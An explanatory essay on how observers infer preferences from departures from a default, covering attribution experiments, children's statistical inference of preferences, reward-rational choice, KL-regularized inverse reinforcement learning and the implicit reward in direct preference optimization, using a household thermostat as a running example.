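# Inferring preferences from departures from a default, and how the default biases the inference

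## What it means to read behaviour against a default

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists use it to predict which cars or refrigerators people will buy, psychologists study it as an ordinary human skill, and engineers build it into software and robots so that people don't have to specify every preference in advance. One common form compares behaviour with a default, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. A system sets or proposes a default, the person changes it or leaves it alone, and the system revises its estimate of what the person likes.

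A household assistant might set the living room heating to 19 degrees Celsius at six in the evening. The resident then either turns the dial up to 21 or leaves it alone.

Turning the dial from 19 to 21 degrees is fairly strong evidence that the resident preferred 21 at that moment, by enough to get up from the sofa and change it. It does not show what the resident wants on other evenings (a guest may have been cold), or whether 21 is the ideal temperature or just a round number. Leaving the dial alone is much weaker evidence of a preference for 19. The resident may like 19 degrees, but may also have been out, not noticed the temperature, not known how to override the assistant, or found the room a little cool but not enough to get up.

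The starting temperature also affects where the room ends up. Suppose the resident would like 21 degrees, but adjusts the thermostat only when the room is more than a degree and a half away from that. If the assistant starts at 19, the resident changes it to 21, but if it starts at 20, the resident leaves it there. The resident's preference is the same in both cases, but an assistant that assumes the final temperature is the one the resident wants will record two different preferences. Economists call this a default effect, which is a change in what people choose that comes only from which option is the default. They have also measured it in decisions with much higher stakes.

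### Rewards, demonstrations and the options a person had

A machine that learns what someone wants usually does so by estimating a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or course of action a numerical score, with higher scores for what the person wants more. For the heating, it might score every combination of temperature, hour and fuel cost. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) explains that researchers have tried to learn reward functions from people because it is hard to write one by hand that always produces the intended behaviour.

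A demonstration is behaviour that the learning system observes and treats as evidence of what the person wants. People often give demonstrations on purpose, for instance by guiding a robot's arm through a task, but in a broader sense a turn of the dial counts too, even if the resident did not mean to teach anything. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from observed behaviour by searching for one under which that behaviour would have been a sensible choice. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well.

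Whether a choice was sensible depends on what else the person could have done. Researchers use the term "choice set" for the options that the observer assumes the person was choosing among. When a system shows someone two films and asks for the better one, the choice set is those two films. When someone hits a robot's off switch, the choice set is implicit. Jeon and colleagues assume that the person could have either pressed the switch or done nothing, which would have let the robot carry on with its planned movement. Pressing the switch is therefore evidence that the person preferred a robot standing still to that movement, and the robot can lower its score for similar movements in future. The turn of the dial works in the same way, with "leave it at 19" as the rejected alternative. Jeon and colleagues warn that the designer may get an implicit choice set wrong, because nobody observes it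 directly, and that this can make the estimate of the reward worse.

### Three meanings of "default"

The word "default" gets attached to three different things in this subject. The thermostat case is simple enough to pull them apart.

The default in the strict sense is the option that takes effect if nobody acts. In the example it is 19 degrees, a fact about the device that anyone with access to the settings can look up.

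A person's habit is different from a device's default. Suppose the resident has turned the dial to 21 degrees on coming home every evening for ten years and now does it without looking. People would naturally call 21 degrees the resident's default, although the device never goes there by itself. Habit and default can give opposite readings of the same evening. An assistant that compares each evening with its own setting will register a correction every day, but if it uses the resident's routine instead, it will register something unusual only when the resident walks past the dial.

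The baseline is what the observer assumes the person would have done without the preference being inferred. This assumption may match neither the device's default setting nor what the person would actually have done. A designer might assume that a resident with no strong feelings leaves the heating at 19 degrees, does what the neighbours do, or picks a temperature at random. The choice of baseline changes what the observer can infer from the same turn of the dial. Against a baseline of 19 degrees, a move to 21 suggests that the resident likes warmth. If the baseline is what the neighbours do, and they all move to 21 as well, the same move shows only that this resident is like them.

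A departure is an observed action that differs from the default or from the baseline. It matters which, because an action can differ from one and match the other. For example, a resident who always overrides the device but does exactly what the neighbours do has departed from the default but not from a baseline built on the neighbours' behaviour.

### How people draw the inference

People reason in much this way about one another. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) set out the logic using a theory that Edward Jones and Keith Davis had published two years earlier. If an observer already knows that everyone favours the prohibition of alcohol, the observer learns nothing new about a person by watching them vote for it. An act is informative about a person when it was unlikely beforehand and the person was free to do otherwise. Both conditions are necessary, because a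 surprising statement made under orders may reflect only the orders.

Small children respond to the first condition. Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, showed three- and four-year-olds a squirrel puppet that took five toys of one kind, say red discs, out of a box. The puppet did the same thing for every child, but the box held only red discs for one group, half red discs for another and 18% red discs for the rest, with blue flowers making up the remainder. Each child then picked the toy they thought the puppet liked from a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder that had not been in the box. The experimenter ran the procedure twice, with different toys each time.

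In *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), children chose the toy that Squirrel had taken in an average of 0.96 of two tries when the box held only that toy, 1.29 when it made up half the box, and 1.67 when it made up 18%. The baseline here is random drawing. If the box were large, random draws would produce five red discs in a row every time from the first box, about once in 32 attempts from the second, and about once in 5,300 from the third. The children chose the toy more often when Squirrel's draw was less likely to be chance, but the increase was much smaller than the change in those odds.

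The figure of 0.96 is higher than the 0.67 out of two that a child guessing among three toys would average. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* describes the children in that group as choosing at random, and the gap was not statistically significant. But Lucas and colleagues point out that a real gap would make sense, because Squirrel did not have to take anything. A child who counts "take nothing" as one of Squirrel's options has some reason to think he likes discs even when the box holds only discs. When Lucas and colleagues added one such unseen option to their mathematical model of the children's reasoning, its predictions moved closer to the children's answers. They also derived a testable prediction that the tilt towards the red disc should disappear if the experimenter makes it clear that Squirrel has to pick something. What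 a choice shows depends on whether doing nothing was a real possibility, and the same question arises for the resident on the sofa.

In a second experiment by Kushnir and colleagues, toddlers of about 20 months watched a live adult take five toys of one kind from a box and play with them happily. That kind made up either 18% or 82% of the box's contents. The toddlers inferred a preference only when the toy was scarce, so neither the adult's consistent choice nor her evident pleasure was enough on its own to suggest one.

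An improbable choice suggests that the chooser meant to make it, but not necessarily that the chooser liked the result. Balakrishnan (2012), in *Five-Year-Old Children Integrate Jointly Across Probabilistic and Social Domains When Inferring Preferences*, tried to separate the two. In the study, 64 children aged three to five watched a puppet armadillo draw the same toy five times from a jar and react to each one with "yay!" or "yuck!" Balakrishnan concluded that the children used both the rarity of the toy and the reaction to infer the puppet's preferences, though the overall effect of the reaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

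With adults, the baseline is often a social role. A job candidate who acts as the job requires might have that character, or might just want the job. Jones, Davis and Gergen reported in 1961 that observers learned more from behaviour that was out of line with a role than from behaviour in line with it. *Information Cues and Attributions based on role behavior*, a later article in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, calls this result classic, but argues that a 1972 attempt to extend it confounded how people performed a role with which occupation they held, and that occupation alone could have produced the 1972 result. In *Role Performance and Person Perception*, Colomy and Rhoades report an experiment in which in-role and out-of-role behaviour were about equally informative. A role is probably a useful baseline only where observers share a clear idea of what it demands.

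One experiment by Jones and Harris supports that reading. Students at Duke University heard a recorded speech for or against racial segregation, delivered by an actor playing a student from New Jersey or from Georgia. The recording made clear whether the speaker had chosen his side or an experimenter had assigned it. Listeners then estimated his real views on a scale from 15 (strongly for segregation) to 105 (strongly against). When the Northerner spoke against segregation, as listeners expected, their estimates were almost the same whether he had chosen his side (90.1) or been assigned it (89.5). When he spoke in favour, the estimates differed widely, at 37.7 if he had chosen his side and 59.7 if he had been assigned it.

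The reverse pattern should have appeared for the Southerner, but it did not. Listeners took his speech for segregation as much stronger evidence of his views when he had chosen it (28.9) than when he had not (47.9), although this was supposedly what people expected him to say. Jones and Harris attribute this to considerable disagreement about segregation among Southern students, which their own participants' attitudes bore out. Knowing that a student came from Georgia therefore gave listeners no firm expectation to compare the speech against.

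### Reading attitudes into assigned essays

The best-known result in the 1967 paper concerns the other condition, freedom. In the first experiment, 51 students each read an essay of about 200 words on Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a political science exam. The exam question, printed above the essay, either required the writer to criticise Castro's Cuba, required the writer to defend it, or let the writer choose. Readers then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (most hostile to Castro) to 70 (most favourable).

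| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

If readers had attributed the direction of the assigned essays entirely to the instructor, the two scores in the bottom row would have been about equal, but assigning the direction only halved the gap between the scores. This is an example of correspondence bias, the tendency to read a disposition into behaviour that the situation largely explains.

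Jones and Harris wondered whether some readers had overlooked the instructions, so they ran the study again with speeches for a college debate, where students know that people argue for sides they do not believe in. Assigned speeches still produced scores of 41.3 and 23.7. Readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech rated the writer's freedom at only 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, so they had understood the constraint well enough. Some readers first wrote an assigned speech themselves, but this made no systematic difference.

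This second experiment also tested departures directly. Some readers saw a speech that balanced arguments on both sides, from a writer whose team adviser had told him to take one side. When the instruction was to attack Castro, two groups of readers rated the writer's sympathy for Castro at 42.0 and 39.3. When the instruction was to defend Castro, readers of the same speech rated it at 33.0. Readers were therefore judging the speech against the instruction, as they should under the theory, but they made only a limited adjustment for it. A writer who gave a balanced speech despite an order to attack Castro seemed no more sympathetic to Castro than one who had defended Castro as instructed.

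The readers' inference may be partly justified, because the assigned writers still picked their own arguments, and a fluent case for Castro may hint at some sympathy for him. Jones and Harris say that they would have expected no effect if the writer had merely read out a prepared text. Still, they judged that readers gave the essays more weight than a rational analysis would. According to *Possible Explanations*, a Carleton College teaching page on the experiment, researchers have replicated the effect with the same design for over 30 years, mostly with American students.

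### The central problem

Leaving a default in place is like writing an assigned essay, because something other than the person's wishes helped to produce the behaviour. An observer who ignores that will read too much into what the person did. A preset temperature influences people less strongly than an instructor does, but its influence is harder to see. The readers in 1967 had the instruction in print in front of them, while a heating assistant has only a log of temperatures, which doesn't show whether a resident is content with the temperature or isn't paying attention to it.

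Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with than random ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, note that methods for inferring preferences usually assume that people choose what is best for them apart from random noise, but real lapses tend to be systematic. They give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking accurately and still be wrong about what the smoker values. In one of their simulations, a diner ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that ignores temptation infers that the diner prefers doughnuts. The paper's model, which allows for temptation, puts the probability that the diner prefers the café at 0.59.

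Evans and colleagues studied temptation and false beliefs, not defaults, but a default can mislead in the same way because it pushes in the same direction every time. Random slips tend to cancel out over many evenings. But a resident who would like 21 degrees and never quite bothers to get up leaves the temperature at 20 every evening, and each evening makes the assistant more confident, wrongly, that the resident prefers 20. To correct for this, the assistant would need to know what the resident would have done from a different starting temperature, which it can't observe while it keeps starting at 20.

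## How a departure becomes evidence about a reward

An observer can learn about preferences from a departure only by assuming some link between what people want and what they do. Given that link, the observer calculates how likely the action would have been under each candidate reward function, then puts more weight on the candidates that made it likely. Researchers commonly use two formulas for the link. One treats doing nothing as an ordinary option that the person turned down. The other gives the baseline its own term, and changing that term can change which option the person seems to like best.

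### Choosing, with "do nothing" on the list

Jeon and colleagues call their formula reward-rational choice. It starts from the choice set, written C.

A reward function scores what a robot does, so it has no score for a person's push on the arm or press of a button. Jeon and colleagues therefore add a grounding function, ψ (psi), which translates each of the person's options into the robot movement that would result. Pressing the off switch halfway through a task translates into the movement so far, followed by standing still until time runs out. Doing nothing translates into the whole movement the robot had planned.

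The last ingredient is a rule for how likely the person is to pick each option:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The left side is the probability that the person picks option c, given a reward function r and the choice set C. On the right, r(ψ(c)) is the reward of the movement that option c leads to. The exponential function, exp, makes every score positive and turns a fixed gap in reward into a fixed ratio of probabilities. The sum Σ runs over every option c′ in the choice set, so the probabilities add up to one. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they become almost certain to pick the best option.

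Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential rule from the idea that people settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. If an observer knows only how far a person falls short of the best available reward on average, the exponential rule is the pattern of choice that fits this knowledge with the fewest further assumptions. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe another justification from Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, in which an agent starts out indifferent between its actions and can put only limited effort into finding out which are better.

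To get from the choice back to the reward, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r)

P(r) is the probability the observer gave to reward function r before seeing the choice c, P(r | c) is the probability afterwards, and ∝ means "proportional to". If the person makes several choices, and each depends only on the reward, the observer multiplies together the probabilities of those choices given r.

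In the thermostat example from the previous section, suppose the assistant has started the heating at 19 degrees and thinks it equally likely that the resident values 21 degrees one point more than 19 or one point less. With β = 2, a resident who prefers 21 turns the dial with probability 0.88, and one who prefers 19 turns it with probability 0.12. If the resident turns the dial, the assistant's probability that they prefer 21 therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

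One evening of inaction lowers the assistant's probability that the resident wants 21 degrees from 0.5 to 0.12, as large a step as turning the heat up would cause in the other direction. After three such evenings, the probability is about one in 400. The formula does not treat "leave it alone" as a weaker signal than "turn it up", because both are options with rewards.

An observer can correct this by including the opt-out cost, which is the effort, time or attention needed to leave the default. If getting up subtracts one point from the resident's reward, a resident who wants the warmth turns the dial with probability 0.5, and one who doesn't want it does so with probability 0.018. A turn of the dial now raises the probability of the warm preference to 0.97, while an evening of inaction lowers it only to 0.34. This fits the common-sense view that acting is stronger evidence than not acting,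 but the assistant reaches that result only if it uses the right opt-out cost.

### Corrections, improvements and the off switch

When β is very large, the observer rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better than the one the person took. Jeon and colleagues apply the formula to many kinds of feedback, three of which are departures from something the robot was already doing.

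| What the person does | Options in the choice set | What the options translate into | What follows if the person is highly reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push, including none | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position | This push gives a path at least as good as any other push would |
| Supplies an improved path | The improved path and the robot's own | The two paths themselves | The improved path is at least as good as the robot's |
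| Switches the robot off | Off, or do nothing | Standing still from now on, or the planned movement | Stopping is at least as good as carrying on |

The first two rows can describe the same physical event but support different conclusions. If someone pushes a robot's arm ten centimetres away from a vase, an observer who treats the push as a correction infers that ten centimetres was better than five or twenty, because the choice set included all three. If the observer treats it as an improvement, they infer only that ten centimetres was better than none. The second reading is safer when the person may have pushed only until the danger passed. Switching the robot off is even vaguer evidence, because it doesn't indicate what a good plan would look like.

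A departure is also evidence only about features that differ between the options. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot crosses a grid to reach a goal, with a rug in the way. A correction that moves the path off the rug is evidence against reward functions that favour the rug. It gives no information about the value of the goal, because every corrected path still ends there.

Their case study with a robot arm considered 1,371 ways of weighing efficiency against distance from the table and distance from a person. A reward function specified by a designer first narrowed these candidates. The robot then proposed an inefficient path that stayed too close to the table, and the simulated user replaced it with a more direct one. This single improvement eliminated candidates that gave up a lot of efficiency to stay near the table, but some of those remaining still produced bad movements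 in new surroundings. After one more comparison, between two complete paths, all the surviving candidates behaved correctly in all four environments, two used for training and two for testing.

The default a person departs from is sometimes their own expectation. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations. They therefore interpret a punishment as a preference for the movement the person expected, which the robot may never have seen. A robot that interprets punishment only in relation to its own plan can't distinguish a bad performance from a decent one that fell short of the person's expectations.

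The choice set can also be too small because it leaves out other kinds of feedback. Someone who switches a robot off could usually have pushed it, told it what to do, or done nothing instead. Jeon and colleagues call choosing one kind of feedback over another a "meta-choice" and propose treating it as further evidence. For example, switching the robot off suggests that the person didn't think a nudge would fix the problem.

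### Giving the baseline its own term

Reward-rational choice contains a baseline that is easy to miss. When β is zero, preferences have no influence, and the formula predicts that the person is equally likely to pick each option in the choice set. A designer who lists two temperatures therefore assumes, without observing anyone, that a resident with no preference leaves the dial alone half the time. Listing ten temperatures changes that assumed rate to one time in ten.

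The second formula replaces the even split with whatever baseline the observer thinks is realistic. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, use a version that, for a single situation, comes to this:

π(a) = μ(a) · exp((Q(a) − V) / ε)

Here a is an action, such as setting the dial to 21 degrees, and π(a) (pi) is the probability that the person takes it. The reference policy, μ (mu), gives its probability under the baseline. Q(a) is the total value of the action to the person, including what it leads to later. V is a single number for the whole situation that makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature ε (epsilon), which is unrelated to room temperature, sets how much value it takes for the person to depart from the baseline. When ε is large, the person stays close to μ even if something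 better is available.

The formula follows from a simple trade-off. Suppose the person chooses the probabilities π(a) to make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − ε · Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / μ(a))

The first sum is the average value of what the person does. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and here penalizes behaving differently from the baseline. Making action a slightly more likely adds, per unit of probability, Q(a) to the average value and ε · (log(π(a) / μ(a)) + 1) to the penalty. At the best mixture, the difference between these two amounts must be the same for every action, because otherwise the person could do better by shifting probability from one action to another. So Q(a) − ε · log(π(a) / μ(a)) equals the same constant, V, for all actions, and rearranging gives the formula. Since the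 probabilities must sum to one, V equals ε · log Σ μ(a) · exp(Q(a) / ε).

Taking logarithms turns the formula into a recipe for reading value from behaviour:

log(π(a) / μ(a)) = (Q(a) − V) / ε

The log-ratio on the left side is positive when the person takes an action more often than the baseline would, negative when less often, and zero when the two match. V is the same for every action, so it cancels when an observer compares two actions. The observer can therefore rank the actions by value using only π and μ, and can also calculate how far apart their values are if ε is known.

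When μ is uniform, giving every action the same probability, the formula reduces to the exponential rule from reward-rational choice, with β equal to 1/ε. Cundy and Filan's agent that "starts out indifferent" is this special case. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) remark in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* that a uniform policy is not an obvious choice to pull an agent towards, particularly when the agent has many possible actions.

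Galashov and colleagues propose learning μ instead. Their artificial agents train alongside a second policy that never receives information about the current goal. A simulated humanoid walks in much the same way wherever it is heading, and an agent in a maze mostly moves forward, so the second policy learns to walk or to move forward. The best such policy is the average of the agent's behaviour over all the situations that look alike once the goal is hidden. They call it a "default policy", though in the terms used here it is a baseline, since it doesn't take effect when nobody acts. They wanted it to speed up training, not to infer anyone's preferences, but it is close to what an observer needs, which is a model of what someone would do if the preference in question had no influence.

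For the thermostat, the assistant could estimate μ from many households whose heating also starts at 19 degrees. Most of them will leave it there, partly out of inertia. That inertia would then appear in both μ and π and cancel in the ratio, if this resident is about as inert as the average household. If the assistant used a uniform μ instead, the resident's inertia would remain in the ratio.

Even when μ is right, the log-ratio leaves an offset undetermined for each situation, because V is unknown and can differ between situations. Chen and colleagues prove that their method first recovers values only up to this offset. An assistant could learn that the resident prefers 21 to 19 on both cold and mild evenings without learning whether a cold evening at 21 is better than a mild one at 19. Chen and colleagues estimate the offsets in a separate step, and their results on the tested tasks got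 worse when they left it out.

Q also combines present and future reward. A resident may turn the heating up because the room is cold now or because guests arrive in an hour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that in the uniform case, even an observer who knows someone's policy perfectly can assign any values to the situations and still find a reward function that fits both those values and the behaviour exactly. With three settings, the observer must infer three rewards in each situation, but the settings' frequencies add up to one, so only two of them are independent. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same preferences in sufficiently different environments removes the ambiguity, except for a constant added to every reward.

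Chen and colleagues tested their method on six simulated tasks, including mazes, a robot kitchen and a robot hand holding a pen. The recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, the highest of the nine methods compared. However, the demonstrators were experts with a clear goal, unlike most people who use a thermostat.

### Three thermostat settings and two baselines

Suppose the heating can end the evening at 19, 21 or 23 degrees, and over many evenings the resident leaves it at these settings with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To infer which setting the resident likes best, the assistant calculates the log-ratios against two baselines, using natural logarithms. The first baseline gives each setting a probability of one third. The second accounts for the heating starting at 19, and assumes that someone with no particular preference would leave it there 80% of the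 time.

| Setting | Observed frequency (π) | Log-ratio with equal baseline (μ = 1/3 each) | Second baseline (μ) | Log-ratio with second baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 degrees | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.8 | −0.29 |
| 21 degrees | 0.3 | −0.11 | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| 23 degrees | 0.1 | −1.20 | 0.1 | 0 |

With the equal baseline, the settings rank in order of how often the resident chose them. With the second baseline, 19 degrees drops from first to last. The resident chose it most often, but less often than someone with no preference would have. The top setting is now 21 degrees, which the resident chose three times as often as the baseline predicts.

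The gap between 21 and 23 degrees is 1.10 in both columns, because each baseline treats those two settings alike. The default, 19 degrees, is 0.69 above 21 with the equal baseline and 1.39 below it with the second. Replacing a flat baseline with one that accounts for the default changes only how the default compares with the departures, not how the departures compare with each other.

No amount of extra data on this resident would show which column is right, because both fit the frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 perfectly. The assistant has to get μ from another source. Chen and colleagues found in experiments that changing the reference policy affects how well the recovered reward works.

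### Why a rare departure counts for more

A probability can't exceed one, so the log-ratio of an action can't exceed log(1/μ(a)). This limits how much anyone can show by doing what the baseline already predicts. A resident who leaves the heating at 19 degrees every evening for a year reaches a log-ratio of 0.22, because the baseline gave that setting a probability of 0.8. A resident who turns it to 21 every evening reaches 2.30, because the baseline gave that setting a probability of 0.1. If only one household in a hundred would have chosen 21, the maximum would be 4.61.

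Suppose the assistant is comparing two explanations: the resident has the preferences behind the frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, or has none and follows the second baseline. An evening at 21 degrees is three times as likely under the first explanation as under the second, so it triples the odds of the first. An evening at 19 is three quarters as likely, so it multiplies those odds by 0.75. It takes nearly four evenings at 19 to cancel one at 21. A choice is stronger evidence of a preference when it would be rare without one, which is also why the children in the squirrel experiment learned more when the puppet's toy was scarce in the box.

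An unlikely action is evidence of a preference only if that preference would have made it more likely. The baseline gives 23 degrees the same low probability as 21, but the resident picks 23 exactly as often as the baseline predicts, so an evening at 23 does not change the odds.

Rare departures carry the most information about a preference, but inferences from them are also the most sensitive to errors in the baseline, because the probabilities involved are small and hard to estimate. Suppose the true baseline is 0.89 for 19 degrees and 0.01 for 21, instead of the assumed 0.8 and 0.1. Both figures are off by nine percentage points, but the log-ratio for 19 degrees changes by 0.11 and the one for 21 by 2.30. Accidents can cause a similar error. If a child knocks the dial to an odd setting and μ doesn't allow for that, the assistant will mistake the knock for a strong preference.

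### The same log-ratio inside a language model

Companies that train language models face a version of this problem on a large scale. They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the model to produce answers people like. The usual method was to train a separate reward model on the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score, with a penalty for straying too far from a reference model. The reference model was usually the language model from before this stage of training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the separate reward model was unnecessary.

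Their argument begins with the same trade-off between reward and distance from a baseline. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best model satisfies π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / ε) / Z(x), where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. (Rafailov and colleagues write β where this formula has ε, but their β works in the opposite direction to the one in reward-rational choice.) Solving for the reward gives:

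r(x, y) = ε · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + ε · log Z(x)

The second term would take a great deal of computation, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But people compared two answers to the same prompt, and the standard model of such comparisons depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. The resulting training rule uses only the two models' probabilities and raises the log-ratio of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one. The first term on the right is the model's implicit reward.

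As with the heating, the implicit reward depends on the change from the baseline, not on the frequency. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.02 and answer B a probability of 0.001. After training, A is still at 0.02 and B has risen to 0.004. The trained model is still more likely to write A, by a factor of five, but B has the higher implicit reward because its log-ratio is 1.39 and A's is zero.

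Outsiders who want to infer an implicit reward don't always have the reference model. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests how reward models hold up under realistic disturbances, sets π_ref to 1 in that case, so the reward depends only on the trained model's own probabilities. This again uses the equal baseline, so any answer that was common before training gets a higher inferred reward for having been common.

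*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that the implicit reward matches the reward that produced a model, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The proof assumes that the model is the true optimum for that reward, which real training does not achieve. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) therefore treat the log-ratio as the reward that a model ended up expressing, which may differ from the one its trainers used.

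Hamidieh and colleagues also found evidence that log-ratios carry usable information. They combined the log-ratios of models trained on separate rewards to predict the result of training on a mixture of those rewards, and recovered most of the gain from actual training. But when they trained 20 small models on 20 different rewards, such as formality or readability, the log-ratios varied along only about half as many directions as the rewards did. Different rewards can evidently produce similar departures, which limits how finely the rewards can be told apart.

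A language model usually can't represent the true reward exactly, so training finds the nearest one it can represent. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), which one is nearest depends on how often each pair of answers appeared in the data. As a result, training can reverse some of the preferences people expressed, or leave the model with a lower average reward than it had before.

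### How well the implicit reward generalises

An estimate of what people want is most useful when it extends to cases nobody has judged yet. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reported that implicit rewards consistently did worse than separately trained reward models in tests on models with two to seven billion parameters. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause. They trained both kinds of reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same six language models of one to eight billion parameters. They then measured how often each ranked new pairs of answers correctly, where guessing would score 0.5.

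| Training data | Test answers | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar to training | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| General chat | Reworded or translated | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Maths | Similar to training | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Maths | Maths from another source | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The implicit reward did worse than a separate reward model when the same kind of task was worded differently, and about as well or better on a different kind of task. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. It is computed from the probabilities of particular words, so training that raises it for one answer can lower it for another with the same meaning. A separate reward model scores an internal representation of the answer, which tends to be similar for answers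 with similar meanings.

Razin and colleagues showed this in a small controlled experiment. They trained models to favour four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward ranked those original answers perfectly. When they rephrased the answers, the separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. The implicit rewards had reversed the preference, almost always scoring the rephrased disagreement higher than the rephrased agreement.

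Razin and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap. One was that an implicit reward has a harder task, because the same model must both judge answers and write them. They trained models to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, which is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward classified 99% of new cases correctly, although the model behind it could not produce a single valid route. They also removed the reference model from the calculation and found that it did not explain the gap either. The weakness on reworded answers is therefore separate from the problem of a badly chosen baseline, and correcting μ would not fix it.

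## What goes wrong when the assumed baseline is wrong

An observer who uses the wrong baseline usually can't tell. The estimated rewards can fit a person's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong, because the estimate adjusts to compensate for any error in the baseline. In the heating example, the assistant might misjudge how often a resident with no preference would leave the dial alone, which temperatures the resident considered, or how the resident gets from wanting a temperature to setting one.

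### The wrong reference policy

Suppose that μ is the true baseline and the observer uses a different one, m, in the log-ratio formula. To reproduce the same behaviour π, the observer has to infer a distorted value for each action:

Q′(a) = Q(a) + ε · log(μ(a) / m(a)) + a constant

The observer overrates actions that are more common under the true baseline than under the assumed one, and underrates those that are less common. In the earlier three-setting example, if the true baseline probability is 0.8 for 19 degrees and 0.1 for 21, an assistant that assumes equal probabilities will overrate 19 relative to 21 by ε · log 8, or about 2.08ε.

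Demonstrations alone can't separate the baseline from the reward, because under the same equation any baseline that gives every action some probability can be paired with values that fit the behaviour. An observer could even set m equal to the observed behaviour, and would then conclude that the resident acts only from habit and has no preferences. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two takes additional assumptions, and their method requires the user to supply μ.

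They also tested how much the choice of baseline, μ, matters. They took demonstrations from expert agents controlling three simulated bodies and ran their method twice on the same data, changing only μ. One run used a uniform baseline. The other used a Gaussian (bell-shaped) baseline whose centre and width were set for each situation by a neural network, which was frozen before the experiment and never fitted to the demonstrations. The table gives the return, the total reward per episode in the original task, with standard deviations.

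| Simulated body | Uniform baseline | Gaussian baseline | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 285 ± 28 | 208 ± 7 | 316 |
| Walker2d | 4,933 ± 53 | 4,722 ± 230 | 5,861 |
| Hopper | 3,414 ± 210 | 3,868 ± 80 | 4,098 |

Switching to the Gaussian baseline reduced the return on Swimmer from 90% to 66% of the expert's and raised it on Hopper from 83% to 94%. The difference on Walker2d was smaller than the standard deviation of the Gaussian runs.

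The Hopper result is odd because the uniform baseline scored worse even though it was arguably the correct one. The experts were trained with soft actor-critic, which rewards agents for keeping their actions varied, and this amounts to a uniform μ.

### Why a high return can hide a wrong reward

Return measures what an agent does with a reward function in one environment, so it can miss large errors that don't affect the agent's choices there. Suppose the resident's true scores for 19, 21 and 23 degrees are 0, 10 and 9, and the assistant infers 0, 10 and −50. It picks 21 degrees with either set of scores, so the return is the same. If a fault then limits the heating to 19 or 23 degrees, the assistant with the wrong scores picks 19, and the resident gets 0 instead of 9. Return can also understate how good a reward function is, because an agent may train badly on a correct one.

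Chen and colleagues report only returns for this experiment, although on other tasks they compared the recovered rewards directly with the true ones. The results therefore show that the baseline affects how useful the recovered reward is, but not which baseline led to the more accurate reward.

Economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that one common solution is to assume that the reward of one "anchor action" is known in every situation. Doing nothing, with a reward of zero, is an obvious choice of anchor. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous". If the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but the rewards it infers are wrong and its predictions about changed circumstances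 may be too.

Suppose a resident turns the heating up at six whenever guests are due at seven. One reward function assigns reward to a warm room at seven and low fuel use. Another assigns reward to turning the dial at six. Both fit every evening so far. If a new boiler can warm the room in ten minutes, the first predicts that the resident will wait until shortly before seven, and the second predicts no change.

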